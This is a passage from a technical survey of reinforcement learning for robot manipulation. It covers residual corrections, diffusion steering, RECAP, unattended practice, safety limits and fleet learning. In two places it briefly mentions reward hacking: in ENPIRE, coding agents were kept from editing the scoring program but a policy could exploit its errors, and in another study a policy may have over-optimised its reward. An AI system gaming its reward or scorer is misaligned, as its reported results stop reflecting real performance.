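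This suits a policy that has the right plan but carries it out slightly wrong. If a robot always stops 5 millimetres to the left of a socket, a small correction can fix it. If it reaches for the wrong cable 20 centimetres away, a correction limited to one centimetre probably can't. Corrections can add up over many steps, but the frozen policy responds to each new position and may steer the hand back towards the wrong cable. A higher limit would allow larger corrections but also let a half-trained network make dangerous movements.

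Diffusion steering (DSRL), which *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced, works on the noise instead. With a suitable procedure, a diffusion policy always turns the same noise in the same situation into the same action:

action = frozen policy(situation, noise).

DSRL trains a small network to choose the noise. According to *OGPO* (2026), which instead retrains the whole policy, this training can use a standard actor and critic that treat the noise as the action. Developers don't need to calculate the probability of an action or send training signals back through the large model.

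Suppose a policy picks up a mug by its handle for one noise sample in ten and by its rim for the rest. DSRL can learn to choose noise that leads to the handle nearly every time, a change too large for most residual corrections. But if the hand stops 5 millimetres short for every noise sample, DSRL cannot correct the error by choosing different noise. The DSRL paper does not settle how wide a range of behaviour noise can produce.

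A newer method from Physical Intelligence gives the small network more information. Xu and colleagues add a component that compresses a VLA's internal representation of the scene into a short summary, the RL token. They then freeze the VLA and train a small actor and critic on this summary. The actor also receives the chunk of actions that the VLA proposes and learns to edit it. Training penalises large departures from the proposal, and sometimes hides the proposal so that the actor doesn't simply copy it.

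The team used this only for the most precise stage of each task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that these stages became up to three times faster. Training the robot to insert an Ethernet plug took two hours, including 15 minutes of robot movement. The median attempt then took 66 steps, or about 1.3 seconds, compared with 228 steps for the original model and 146 for human operators. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any of the demonstrations.

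| Method | What it trains | What it can change | What it can't easily change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | The whole model | Overall strategy, speed and details | Behaviour with no good examples in the data |
| Residual RL | A small network that adjusts actions | Small, consistent errors | The choice of plan |
| DSRL | A small network that chooses the noise | How often the policy uses each behaviour it can already generate | Errors that all those behaviours share |
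| RL token | A small network that edits proposed chunks | Precision and speed in a difficult stage | Behaviour far from the model's proposal |

Developers should look at why the policy fails before choosing a method. They can run it several times from the same starting position with different noise. If some attempts succeed, DSRL may be enough. If all of them narrowly miss in the same way, a residual correction is more promising. If the policy never produces a workable approach, it needs new demonstrations or corrections and probably retraining. Retraining also makes sense when a task has many stages that each need improvement, as box assembly does.

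Freezing the model also lets developers restore the old behaviour by switching off the addition. Retraining can damage other skills, a problem discussed in the later section on testing and releasing updates. The methods also need different levels of access to the model. Residual corrections require only its actions, DSRL requires control over its noise, and the RL token requires its internal representations. Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through a cloud service in October 2026, with the option to fine-tune them on uploaded data. If a service returned only actions, its customers could still use residual corrections.

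### Returning the experience to a general model

RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combined the specialists' experience in one general model. Its training data includes the attempts that π∗0.6 made during reinforcement learning, along with failures, poor demonstrations and videos of people.

As in RECAP, the input describes the quality of each example. People rate each attempt from 1 to 5 and mark segments that contain mistakes, and the length of the recording gives the speed, whereas RECAP gets its descriptions from a value function. When the robot works, the developers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

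Without further training on any one task, π0.7 roughly matched the π∗0.6 specialists at espresso, laundry and boxes. Its throughput was higher than theirs on varied laundry and box assembly. Ai and colleagues also trained one version without the robots' autonomous attempts and another without the quality descriptions. Both did clearly worse on these tasks, especially in throughput.

A separate experiment on laundry suggests why the descriptions matter. The team trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the human demonstrations, and on all of them. As the team added poorer data, performance kept improving with the descriptions but could get worse without them. A company with thousands of mediocre recordings could therefore still use them, as long as someone labels their quality.

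### How RECAP has worked for other groups

In their November 2026 survey, Kadam and Parsa still describe ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations as the default way to adapt a VLA. Several groups have nevertheless rebuilt RECAP, with mixed results, though they could not repeat the original experiments exactly. *RePO-VLA* notes that the official code and trained models were unavailable, so its comparison used RLinf's open-source *RECAP*. This version trains π0.5 on existing recordings and leaves out the repeated rounds of practice.

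*ViVa* (2026) applied two rounds of RECAP to another VLA, GigaBrain-0, on shirt folding, box packaging and organising paper rolls. Average success rose from 40% with imitation to 63.3% with a value function similar to RECAP's original, and to 80% with one built on a video-generation model. The scores for individual tasks are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per task, so these scores are uncertain.

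*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides a larger but less favourable test, with 120 attempts per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. After training on demonstrations and human corrections, the policies had an average success rate of 81.0% across five tasks. One round of RECAP raised this to about 86%, and the team's version of the RL token method raised it to about 85%. The paper's own method, which trains on successful segments that resemble the moments before failures, reached 97.3%. On packing a phone into its box, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 75.0% with RECAP, although chance could explain a difference of five attempts in 120.

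This is not a fair test of the original RECAP. The team ran only one round, and π∗0.6 also became slower after its first round on box assembly. Their starting policy had never seen advantage labels, whereas π∗0.6 learned to use them from tens of thousands of hours of data. They also trained a separate value function for each task, without the broad pretraining. Their version of the RL token method was also restricted. For example, it could not change the gripper commands, so it could not learn to close the gripper earlier. The results are still relevant to most companies, which don't have Physical Intelligence's data and would have to make similar compromises.

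Part of the difficulty may come from the value function. *SimPT* (2026) points out that standard RECAP trains it on the same recordings that it later labels, so it can memorise how each attempt ended. Suppose an attempt has 1,000 steps left and the robot is about to drop a cable. A value function that has memorised this recording already predicts 1,000 steps, including the time lost to the drop. Fifty steps later it predicts 950, and the advantage is

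−50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0.

The drop looks no worse than any other action. With perfect memorisation, every action in every recording would have an advantage of 0, and the labels would contain no information.

*SimPT* avoids this by labelling each recording with a value function that was not trained on it. It also smooths the predictions over time to remove brief fluctuations. In tests on a real robot inserting an Ethernet cable, these changes raised success from 18 to 24 of 25 scenarios. The improved policy solved all 18 scenarios that the standard policy had solved. If the two policies were equally good, the six scenarios with different results would all favour the same policy only about one time in 32. Better labels therefore probably helped, although the tests covered only one task.

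Other developers are adapting RECAP to different robots. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses it for humanoids in shops, with a VLA that separates vision and reasoning from motor control more strictly than π∗0.6 does. It still always treats human corrections as positive and also restarts from the pretrained models in each round. Developers can use its value function with other VLAs because the function doesn't take the robot's joint positions as input.

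### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and places

Most of these tests measured the robot on the task it had practised, in the same setting. In one exception, π∗0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but Amin and colleagues did not report a comparison with the policy before reinforcement learning, so its performance there may be due mostly to the broad pretraining.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows that gains can carry over to other robots of the same model, despite slight differences in calibration and hardware. Those robots did the same five tasks, so the results don't show whether a policy would also improve in another building or on another task.

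π0.7 did many things that its developers had not deliberately trained it to do. For example, it folded shirts with a pair of larger arms for which the team had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as experienced human operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time. Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. They add that it is hard to be sure what counts as unfamiliar, because such a large dataset may contain related skills.

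They attribute much of this ability to the variety of tasks in the data. When they removed the most varied 20% of the robot data, performance on new short tasks fell much more than when they removed a random 20%. But they tested the version trained without autonomous attempts only on espresso, laundry and boxes, which the full model had practised, so it remains unclear whether practice at folding boxes helps a robot with other tasks.

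Testing both versions on the unfamiliar tasks would largely answer this question. Ai and colleagues have already trained both models and kept autonomous attempts at those tasks out of the training data. Testing both in homes that supplied no data would show whether experience in one place also makes the robot more reliable in another.

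## Practice without a human operator

Most of the robots described so far practised with a person nearby. With HIL-SERL, someone often had to put the parts back after an attempt, and with RECAP someone marked every attempt as a success or a failure. A robot that could practise alone could keep learning overnight. To do so, it needs:

- a way to choose a task that is possible in the current scene
- a way to score its attempts
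- a way to restore the scene, or another task that can start from the scene it has left
- limits that stop it from damaging itself or its surroundings

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a simple system that chooses its own tasks, scores its attempts and usually leaves the scene ready for the next one. A home-made robot arm moves a cube from a square on the table to a tray and back. If a camera shows the cube on the table, the robot runs the policy that puts it in the tray. If the cube is in the tray, it runs the policy that takes it out. The camera image also shows whether the attempt succeeded. If the cube is in neither place, the robot asks for help.

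Even this simple loop was hard to get right. In the camera image, a cube passing over the tray appeared to be inside it, so the developers changed the detector to count a success only once the cube had stopped moving. The policy for filling the tray then failed all five attempts, because every demonstration had started from the arm's home pose but the robot was starting wherever its last attempt had ended. Sending the arm home between attempts fixed this. The policy still succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts in the loop, compared with 10 of 10 when a person had placed the cube. A test with hand-placed objects can therefore overstate how well a policy will handle the scenes it creates itself.

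### Tasks that reset each other

Filling the tray is the forward task and emptying it is the backward task. Each sets up the other, so the robot can practise both without a person resetting the scene. Leave No Trace (2017) trains the forward and backward policies together. However, *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the backward task can be harder than the original one, because the backward policy has to deal with whatever the forward policy leaves behind.

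Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, divided the problem into smaller tasks. Their robot, a four-fingered hand on an arm, had to turn a three-pronged object in its palm. It practised four main tasks:

1. Push the object to the centre of the table.
2. Lift it.
3. Flip it into the palm.
4. Turn it to the required angle.

The team wrote a rule that selected the next task based on the object's current position. If the hand dropped the object while turning it, the robot started again from the first task. Each task had its own actor, critic and replay buffer, so when the robot failed at one task, it could practise another. At first it spent most of its time pushing the object to the centre. As it got better at this, it could practise lifting more often, and then the later tasks. The method works only if success at one task leaves the object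 in a suitable position for the next.

After about 60 hours, the robot turned the object successfully about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it learned in 25 hours to insert a pipe into a wall fitting about 60% of the time. HIL-SERL later reached higher success rates on other tasks in a few hours, but it used demonstrations and human corrections. In simulation, Gupta and colleagues also tested a forward policy paired with a single reset policy, but this pair never reached the later tasks in the sequence.

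### States the robot can't recover from

No learned behaviour can bring back an object that has fallen out of the robot's reach or undo a permanent change, such as a broken glass or a cut zip tie. A robot with a jammed joint may also be unable to free itself. Further training can help only when recovery is possible but beyond the current policy, for example when a mug has landed with its handle underneath.

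During a six-hour run of FIND, a system built by Fang and colleagues, a person had to restore the scene 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward pose, in seven it couldn't separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. Better recovery skills might have prevented up to 28 of these interventions.

Developers can also try to keep the robot out of these states. Leave No Trace stops an attempt when it predicts that the robot won't be able to undo the result. A later method, PAINT, learns to recognise irreversible states and asks for help only when it detects one. Barriers around the table are a simpler way to keep objects within reach.

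It is harder to decide when the robot should stop trying. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, the emptying policy failed twice from the same position, with the gripper hovering a centimetre or two above the cube. The robot would have kept trying, at 48 seconds per attempt. The researchers then tested a rule that called a person after two failures in a row, but it saved no robot time. Attempts to fill the tray straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about as often as usual, so it made sense to try again. The comparison covered only 51 minutes of robot time, and the policies did not learn during it. Telrandhe and Sharma propose choosing the action with the highest

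expected improvement − weighted cost of time, joint movement and human help.

The weights would depend on how much the operator minds interruptions. They have not yet tested this rule on the robot.

### Predicted steps as reward and success detector

In the Google DeepMind study *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) derived both the reward and the success detector from a single prediction, the number of steps remaining until the goal. Their robots pushed plastic blocks around a board, following instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". The team fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on human demonstrations to choose the next action and predict how many steps remained.

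If d is the predicted number of steps left, then

reward = d before the action − d after it,

and the attempt counts as a success when d falls to a small threshold. Suppose the robot is 40 steps from the goal and a push brings it to 37. The reward is +3. If the block then slips away and the prediction rises to 46, the reward is −9.

The predictions reflect how long people took, so a robot that works at the demonstrators' pace gets a reward of about 1 per step. A faster robot gets more, which means the policy can improve on the people it first copied. In a simulated test with two arms, the prediction rose when the robot dropped a peg and stayed high after the robot picked the peg up at an angle that made insertion impossible.

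Practice repeats the following steps:

1. Give the robot an instruction and let it try until the detector registers a success, time runs out or the operator stops it.
2. Calculate the reward for each step and add up the later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9.
3. Make each action more likely in proportion to this total, or less likely if the total is negative.
4. After 16 updates, discard the data and collect more with the new policy.

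This policy-gradient method suits the model because the model outputs actions as text-like tokens and assigns a probability to each one. A frozen copy of the model makes the predictions used to score the policy, so updating the policy doesn't change the scoring.

The approximate results were as follows:

| Experiment | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real blocks, 20% of the demonstrations | 20 hours on 3 or 4 robots | 62–63% | 87–88% |
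| Real blocks, 80% of the demonstrations | 20 hours on 3 robots | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Real banana | 8 hours on 2 robots | 63% | 85% |
| Simulated blocks, 10% of the demonstrations | 10% extra robot time | 45% | 75% |

The block experiments therefore took 60 to 80 robot hours each, and the banana experiment took 16.

On the real robots, using four times as many demonstrations made almost no difference. Practice raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points, with extra attempts equal to only 3% of the full set of demonstrations for this type of task. In simulation, eight times as many demonstrations raised success from 45% to 60%, which was half the gain from practice. But Ghasemipour and colleagues compared practice only with ordinary demonstrations. Human corrections might have raised success more than those did, because they also cover the policy's own mistakes.

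The banana experiment is the most relevant to deployment. The robot's demonstrations contained no bananas, and a banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre. With practice, the robot learned to push it at the middle or the tips, improving from 63% to 85%. The policy that scored 63% had already practised with blocks.

The policies' improvement depended heavily on the reward model's broad pretraining. In simulation, the policies improved much less when the team used a reward model whose vision and language parts had been trained separately. With a reward model trained from random parameters and only a small set of demonstrations, they hardly improved.

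The paper does not describe a separate test in which people judged the real robots' attempts, so the reported rates may depend partly on the model's own success detector, which was not trained on bananas either. The success rate could also fall if practice continued too long. The team doesn't know why, but suggests that the policy may have over-optimised the reward. Developers who use this method need an independent test to decide when to stop practice.

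### Practice on doors and household objects

*Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* (2024) tested practice outside the laboratory. A wheeled robot with one arm learned to open doors, cabinets, drawers and fridges in four university buildings. It started with ten demonstrations on each of 12 objects and then practised on eight others. After five rounds of five attempts per object, which took less than an hour, average success rose from 50% to 95%. On doors with lever handles, it rose from 10% to 90%.

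The robot learned this quickly because it had few choices to make. It grasped the handle and selected from three types of movement: unlock, rotate and open. For each one, the policy set only a few numbers, such as the direction and speed. These movements work for things with handles and hinges but wouldn't help a robot fold a shirt. After each attempt, the robot let go and drove back to its starting position. It used a scripted movement to close the door if it had opened it.

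In the main experiments, a person scored every attempt. On two doors, the researchers also tried scoring attempts automatically with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The robot got a reward if the final image matched "door that is open" better than "door that is closed". Success reached 80% on each door with CLIP, compared with 100% and 80% when a person gave the rewards.

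Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, automated more of the process. Their system, SOAR, ran on five robot arms that handled objects such as toy vegetables, bowls and cloths. It worked as follows:

1. A vision-language model looked at the scene and decided which tasks on a list were possible.
2. The system favoured the tasks that the robot had tried least.
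3. An image-editing model drew a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy tried to reproduce it. This happened five times per attempt.
4. The vision-language model judged the final image.
5. The developers retrained the policy on the attempts that the model had judged successful.

After about 120 robot hours of practice, average success across ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%. In a sample of 546 attempts, the vision-language model correctly labeled every success, but 37% of the attempts it labeled successful had failed.

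SOAR could still learn from these attempts because its policy is given goal images instead of instructions. Suppose the robot fails to open a drawer but the judge counts the attempt as a success. A policy that learns directly from the instruction would learn those movements as the way to open a drawer. SOAR uses images from later in the same recording as the goals, so its policy learns how to reach a scene that the robot did reach. On six tasks, the success rate of SOAR's policy rose from 33% to 65% with data from all the scenes, while that of a policy trained directly on instructions rose from 0% to 28%.

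### Newer systems

FIND gives the robot more practice at the tasks it does badly. A vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks, such as stacking cubes or hanging a mug, are possible. The system then gives each possible task a weight of one minus its recent success rate, with a small minimum so that it never drops a task. If the robot can choose between a task with 90% success and one with 40%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises the harder task about 86% of the time.

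Its policy is a frozen π0.5 with a small network that adds corrections. The robot applies a correction only if the critic predicts that the corrected action will do better than π0.5's original one. Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged 20 attempts per task in each run. Success improved much less when the team removed either the weighting or the critic's check.

Automatic judging has improved greatly since SOAR. The model that FIND uses, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged all 100 test cases correctly from images taken before and after each attempt. It also identified the possible tasks correctly in 96 of 100 scenes. Poor scoring is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures that remained after practice.

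In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to build the practice system. With feedback from people and a few minutes of example recordings, the agents wrote programs to reset the scene, score attempts and enforce safety limits. They then improved the policy without human help by rewriting its training code. The agents couldn't raise the score by changing the finished scoring program, but a policy could still exploit the program's errors.

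The main result is a 99% success rate on tasks that include putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. However, the robot had up to eight retries to complete each task. If eight tries were independent, a 44% success rate per try would be enough to reach 99%. Retrying is useful in practice, but the 99% figure isn't comparable with the single-attempt rates reported for HIL-SERL. All three coding agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two of them failed at it on a real robot.

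*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the human operator's role in HIL-SERL. Its system, AutoSERL, uses a single recorded demonstration to decide when to intervene, how to bring the robot back to safety and when to return control to the policy. It matched HIL-SERL on six tasks that involve a lot of contact. If this holds for other tasks, developers could avoid hours of supervision where one demonstration gives enough guidance.

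### Preventing damage

A robot that explores will try some bad actions, and without an operator nobody can press the stop button. HIL-SERL's controller limits how hard the arm can push, but many cheap arms can't measure force accurately. The door-opening robot instead monitored the electric current in its joints, because a motor draws more current when it strains against something. If the current reached a threshold, the robot stopped the attempt and the policy received a reward of −1. The cut-off protects the arm even before the policy has learned from the penalty to avoid such actions.

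Xiao and colleagues also limited where and how the robot could move. Crossing a limit ended the attempt as a failure and started a reset. Zhou and colleagues put up plexiglass barriers to keep objects on the table during overnight practice. The barriers changed the camera images, so the policy had to handle another difference from its original training data.

Some systems switch to a separate recovery policy when something goes wrong. In *ReBound* (2026), a vehicle learns fast driving by trial and error. After a collision, a controller that doesn't change as the driving policy learns plans a way out. The driving policy regains control only once the vehicle has stayed clear for a set time.

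Practice wears out hardware even when nothing goes wrong. Gupta and colleagues designed their robot hand to run for over 100 hours without breaking, and learning to turn one object took 60 hours. Failed attempts add to the wear. They took up 56% of the policies' running time in Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, so the researchers record how far the joints travel in each attempt as a rough measure of wear.

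These limits mainly protect the robot and the objects around it. A current threshold high enough for an arm to open a heavy door might also let it press hard against a person, so unattended practice in a home would need further safeguards.

### How much human help remained

Descriptions of robot practice as autonomous usually refer to only part of the work.

| Study | What people prepared | Help during practice |
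|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Task order, rewards, motion tracking, scripted arm movement for lifting | None reported |
| *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* | 120 demonstrations, scripted door closing | A person scored every attempt in the main tests |
| Zhou and colleagues | Objects, task lists, barriers | No resets after failed attempts |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Demonstrations | One operator watched up to four robots and reset them |
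| Fang and colleagues | 400 demonstrations, task list | 30 scene recoveries in six hours |
| Xiao and colleagues | Feedback on resets and scoring, example recordings | None in the second stage |

Preparation is done only once, so the work involved matters less if the robot then practises for a long time. Mistakes in preparation can still ruin the results. In a further experiment by Ghasemipour and colleagues, robots practised every kind of instruction, and success seemed to improve across all of them. The researchers left these results out of their main findings because operators had set up some of the robots incorrectly for part of the time.

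Whether people can leave a robot alone depends on how long it can practise without help. FIND needed a person once every 12 minutes on average, and its longest run without help lasted 48 minutes. If left overnight, the robot would have got stuck within the first hour and waited until morning. Most of these systems also practised tasks that are easy to reverse, such as opening and closing a drawer. A robot that cooks or cleans would need fresh ingredients or new dirt before it could try again.

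One person could still look after several robots at once. If each recovery takes two minutes, six robots at FIND's rate of five recoveries per robot hour would keep one person fully occupied. Halving that rate would let the same person look after twelve.

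## Collecting and using data from a fleet of robots

One person can look after several robots, and data from all of them can be used to train a single policy. In fleet learning, robots in different places run the same policy and send their recordings to a central computer, which trains an improved version and sends it back. The main advantage is that a fleet encounters rare problems sooner. If a problem occurs once in 2,000 attempts, a robot making 50 attempts a day encounters it about every 40 days, while a fleet of 100 such robots encounters it two or three times a day.

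### How one failure changes the policy

The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, built by Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, trained one policy on up to 96 robots at once. One of its tasks is to pack a phone, case, charger, cable and manual into a box, which takes two to three minutes. Suppose one robot catches the charger on the edge of its slot and can't get it in. The failure then affects the policy as follows:

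1. An operator labels the attempt as a failure and resets the scene.
2. The robot's site uploads the whole recording, about 1.58 gigabytes, to a cloud server.
3. The system takes a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, keeps the ten closest, and extends each by a second at both ends.
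4. Training continues on successful attempts only, but actions from those ten stretches now come up more often.
5. The robots receive the new policy. In a test with 16 robots, sending one every 500 training steps worked better than sending one every 100 or every 1,500.

The failure only determines which successes the policy copies most, and the policy never copies the failed robot's actions. The extra weight on those successes shrinks by 12% with each later search, so it halves after five or six searches unless similar failures keep occurring.

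This works only if the last few seconds show what went wrong and some robot has succeeded from a similar position. If the robot had gripped the charger badly half a minute earlier, the closest matches would probably show other robots inserting well-gripped chargers, which wouldn't teach it a better grip. Training with only eight robots made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools. The team suggests that so few robots may not have collected successes to match each kind of failure.

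### What to filter and what to emphasise

A recording can pair an action with the wrong camera image. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, an action that the server calculated from the old image may arrive late and be recorded with the new one. The policy would then learn a false connection, and no error message would appear. To prevent this, the 96-robot system tags every message with the identity of the program that sent it and discards any that no longer match. It also discards unfinished attempts. *SOP* installs new policies only between attempts, so no recording mixes two versions.

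Such faults are common in a large fleet. During one working day, faults affected 22 of the 96 robots, and a new fault event occurred every 22 minutes on average. They took up only 1.3% of robot time because the other robots kept working. The team estimates that stopping the whole fleet for five minutes after each event would have reduced the number of attempts by 14%.

Most of the remaining recordings show routine successes. A phone-packing attempt has about 3,500 recorded steps, and a difficult three-second insertion takes up 90 of them, or 2.6%. If training samples all steps equally, more than 97% of the examples show other parts of the task, most of which the policy already does well. Collecting more attempts doesn't change this proportion.

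The team tested this on phone packing with 16 robots. The policy started at 79.2% success. Success fell to 64.2% when the policy trained on the fleet's successes with equal weight, and rose to 86.7% when the system emphasised stretches that resembled failures. With 120 attempts per policy, chance could explain the rise from the starting policy but not the difference between the two training methods. Success with the second method was only 57.5% without the extra second at each end of the stretches, and 70.8% when the extra weight faded faster. Adding fleet data can therefore make a policy worse, even if every recording shows a success.

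*SOP* gives every task an equal share of the training, however many recordings the task has. Within a task, it gives new recordings more weight when the policy predicts their actions badly, up to 80%. However, a policy also predicts careless corrections badly, so this rule can't replace checking the data.

*Learning While Deploying* uses reinforcement learning to train on failures as well as successes. Its value function has to rate similar situations in which robots acted differently. Suppose a quarter of the recorded ways to grip a bottle usually work and the rest usually fail. Averaging the outcomes would give the situation a low value. The system instead predicts the whole range of outcomes and uses a value from the upper part, so the rating reflects the better grips. When the predicted outcomes are very spread out, it uses a lower value to avoid being too optimistic.

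### Bandwidth and privacy

The 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts that day. If each recording was the typical 1.58 gigabytes, they produced about 15.5 terabytes. The team's dedicated 30-gigabit-per-second connection could easily carry this. A home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would need over ten minutes per recording, while each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes. Compression would greatly reduce the upload time, since 1.58 gigabytes is the size of 3,500 sets of three small uncompressed images.

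Some systems also have to send updated models to the robots. *SOP* sends each robot about 780 megabytes per update, even though it leaves out the parts of the model that haven't changed. The 96-robot system avoids this by running the policy on cloud servers, but its robots must then send camera images for every decision and can't work without a connection.

A company that uploaded only failures to save bandwidth would have no examples for a method that learns by copying successes. It would also need to upload a sample of successes, preferably including the difficult moments.

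Privacy restricts collection further. A robot in a home films the people who live there, their letters and their screens. Its owner may agree to send recordings of failures but not continuous recordings. Blurring faces before upload protects people, but it can also hide the cause of a failure, such as a child reaching for the object. A company can sometimes avoid using the original images by recording only which objects were present and where they were, then rebuilding the scene in its own laboratory. The robots in the next example practised on scenes rebuilt in this way, although their developers also kept the recordings.

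### Sorting waste in office buildings

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-year project by Google and its sister company Everyday Robots. Wheeled robots with one arm visited waste stations in offices, each with trays for recycling, compost and landfill, and moved misplaced items to the right tray. The project used 23 robots at 30 stations in three buildings, and the policy learned from 9,527 hours of robot experience in total.

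The data came from four sources:

- A hand-written program that picked up objects at random and succeeded about 20% of the time. It gave the learning algorithm its first successes.
- Simulation, with images altered to look more realistic. Simulated attempts made up half of the training examples.
- "Robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised at 20 stations that staff refilled and shuffled. They made 540,000 attempts in four months.
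- The offices, which supplied 32,500 attempts over 14 months.

Each week, the team deployed the latest policy, collected new attempts, and retrained on everything gathered so far. People labelled the classroom attempts as successes or failures.

The offices supplied less than 6% of the real attempts in these two sets. The classrooms produced about 67 times as many attempts per robot per month as the offices, because classroom robots always had rubbish to sort. Office robots had to wait for people to throw something away, and the pandemic had emptied the buildings for much of the project.

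In the classrooms, the final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced objects in nine difficult scenes based on the offices, while a policy trained only in simulation sorted 67%, so real experience helped. The team also set up a similar scene in each office building. The robots succeeded 93% of the time there and 92.7% of the time in the classrooms, so changing buildings made almost no difference when the scene was similar.

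Rubbish from office workers was harder to sort. The table shows how much the robots reduced contamination, the weight of items in the wrong trays.

| Period | Station visits | Reduction in contamination |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

As people returned to the offices, the robots encountered overfull trays, spilled liquids and packaging too large to grip, so the fall to 39% doesn't mean that the policy got worse. These figures are based on weight and can't be compared directly with the 84%, which is based on the number of objects. They cover only 343 of the project's 3,803 visits.

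It is unclear how much the office data helped, because Herzog and colleagues didn't train a policy without it for comparison. They used the data to train the policy, the software that recognised objects, and the software that made simulated images look real. They also rebuilt the most common office scenes in the classrooms, where the robots could practise each one many times. The deployment may have been most valuable for showing the developers what the robots needed to practise.

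### Dividing a few operators among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends the rules for handing one robot over to a human operator so that they also determine which robots in a fleet get help first. At each step, the system gives every robot a priority score. An operator who starts helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, and free operators go to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

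Their preferred version helps robots in this order:

1. Robots that are stuck and can't continue without a person.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain about what to do, with the most uncertain first.
3. Robots that are likely to get stuck soon.

At the start of training, it leaves stuck robots waiting for a while, because the policy is still poor enough that a freed robot would soon get stuck again, and operators can use the time to show other robots what to do.

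Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, oversee 20 packing robots. A takeover lasts at least 30 seconds and a reset takes 60 seconds. Uncertainty and risk run from 0 to 1, and only values above 0.5 count. Robot 4 has dropped its box on the floor, robot 11 has an uncertainty of 0.9, robot 7 has an uncertainty of 0.6, and robot 15 is confident but has a 0.7 risk of getting stuck. The other 16 robots are below 0.5 on both measures.

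| Time | Ana | Ben | Robots left to continue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts resetting robot 4 | Takes control of robot 11 | 7 and 15 |
| 30 s | Still resetting robot 4 | Robot 11 no longer needs help, but robot 2 is now stuck, so Ben resets it | 15 (robot 7 has recovered by itself) |
| 60 s | Takes control of robot 15 | Still resetting robot 2 | None |

If robot 15 had got stuck while it waited, it would have needed a full reset instead of a short takeover. Helping stuck robots first gets them working again sooner, but it can delay help that would have prevented another robot from getting stuck.

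To compare such rules, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort. For N robots and M operators, it is the average value of

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping).

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the reward is 1 for each completed task and the robots complete 400 tasks in an hour with 59 operator-minutes of help, the return is (2/20) × 400/60, or about 0.67. If a rule that gives the robots more help leads to 440 tasks with 99 operator-minutes, the return falls to 0.44, even though the robots complete 40 more tasks for 40 more minutes of help. A business would prefer the second rule if a task is worth more than a minute of an operator's time.

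Hiring two more operators who never help would double the measure, because M would rise from 2 to 4 while everything else stayed the same. It is therefore suitable for comparing rules with the same number of operators, but not for deciding how many to hire. It also doesn't count damage unless the developers include it in the reward.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors were programs rather than people, and they could switch between robots instantly. With only one supervisor, robots got stuck faster than the supervisor could reset them, which left little time for teaching.

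The rule that made the best use of help during training didn't always produce the best policy. Hoque and colleagues later tested the trained policies with no help except resets. On a task where a robot hand turned a cube, the policy trained with their rule succeeded 6,033 times, while one trained by assigning help at random succeeded 7,360 times. On the two walking tasks, their rule did about as well as the best alternative. A company that wants to improve its policy may therefore need to give some help to robots that don't urgently need it.

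In another test, four real arms pushed blocks with two people helping, and the preferred rule did only slightly better than the others. The researchers think one reason is that people often choose between several equally good pushes. This makes the policy uncertain about which to use, even though any would work.

### Training large models on a fleet

AgiBot's *SOP*, published in January 2026, updates a VLA while the robots work. Ten two-armed robots restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and people took over when necessary. After three hours of training with HG-DAgger, the shared policy succeeded 94% to 98% of the time in each group of tasks.

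The robots receive a finished update within seconds or tens of seconds, but the delay between a mistake and a better policy is longer. The robot has to finish its attempt and upload the data, the central computer has to train on it, and the robot can switch to the new policy only between attempts. The central computer also needs enough examples to change what the policy does.

AgiBot tested how the number of robots affected grocery restocking. The last column multiplies the number of robots by the time they took.

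| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Time to reach 80% | Robot time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours |

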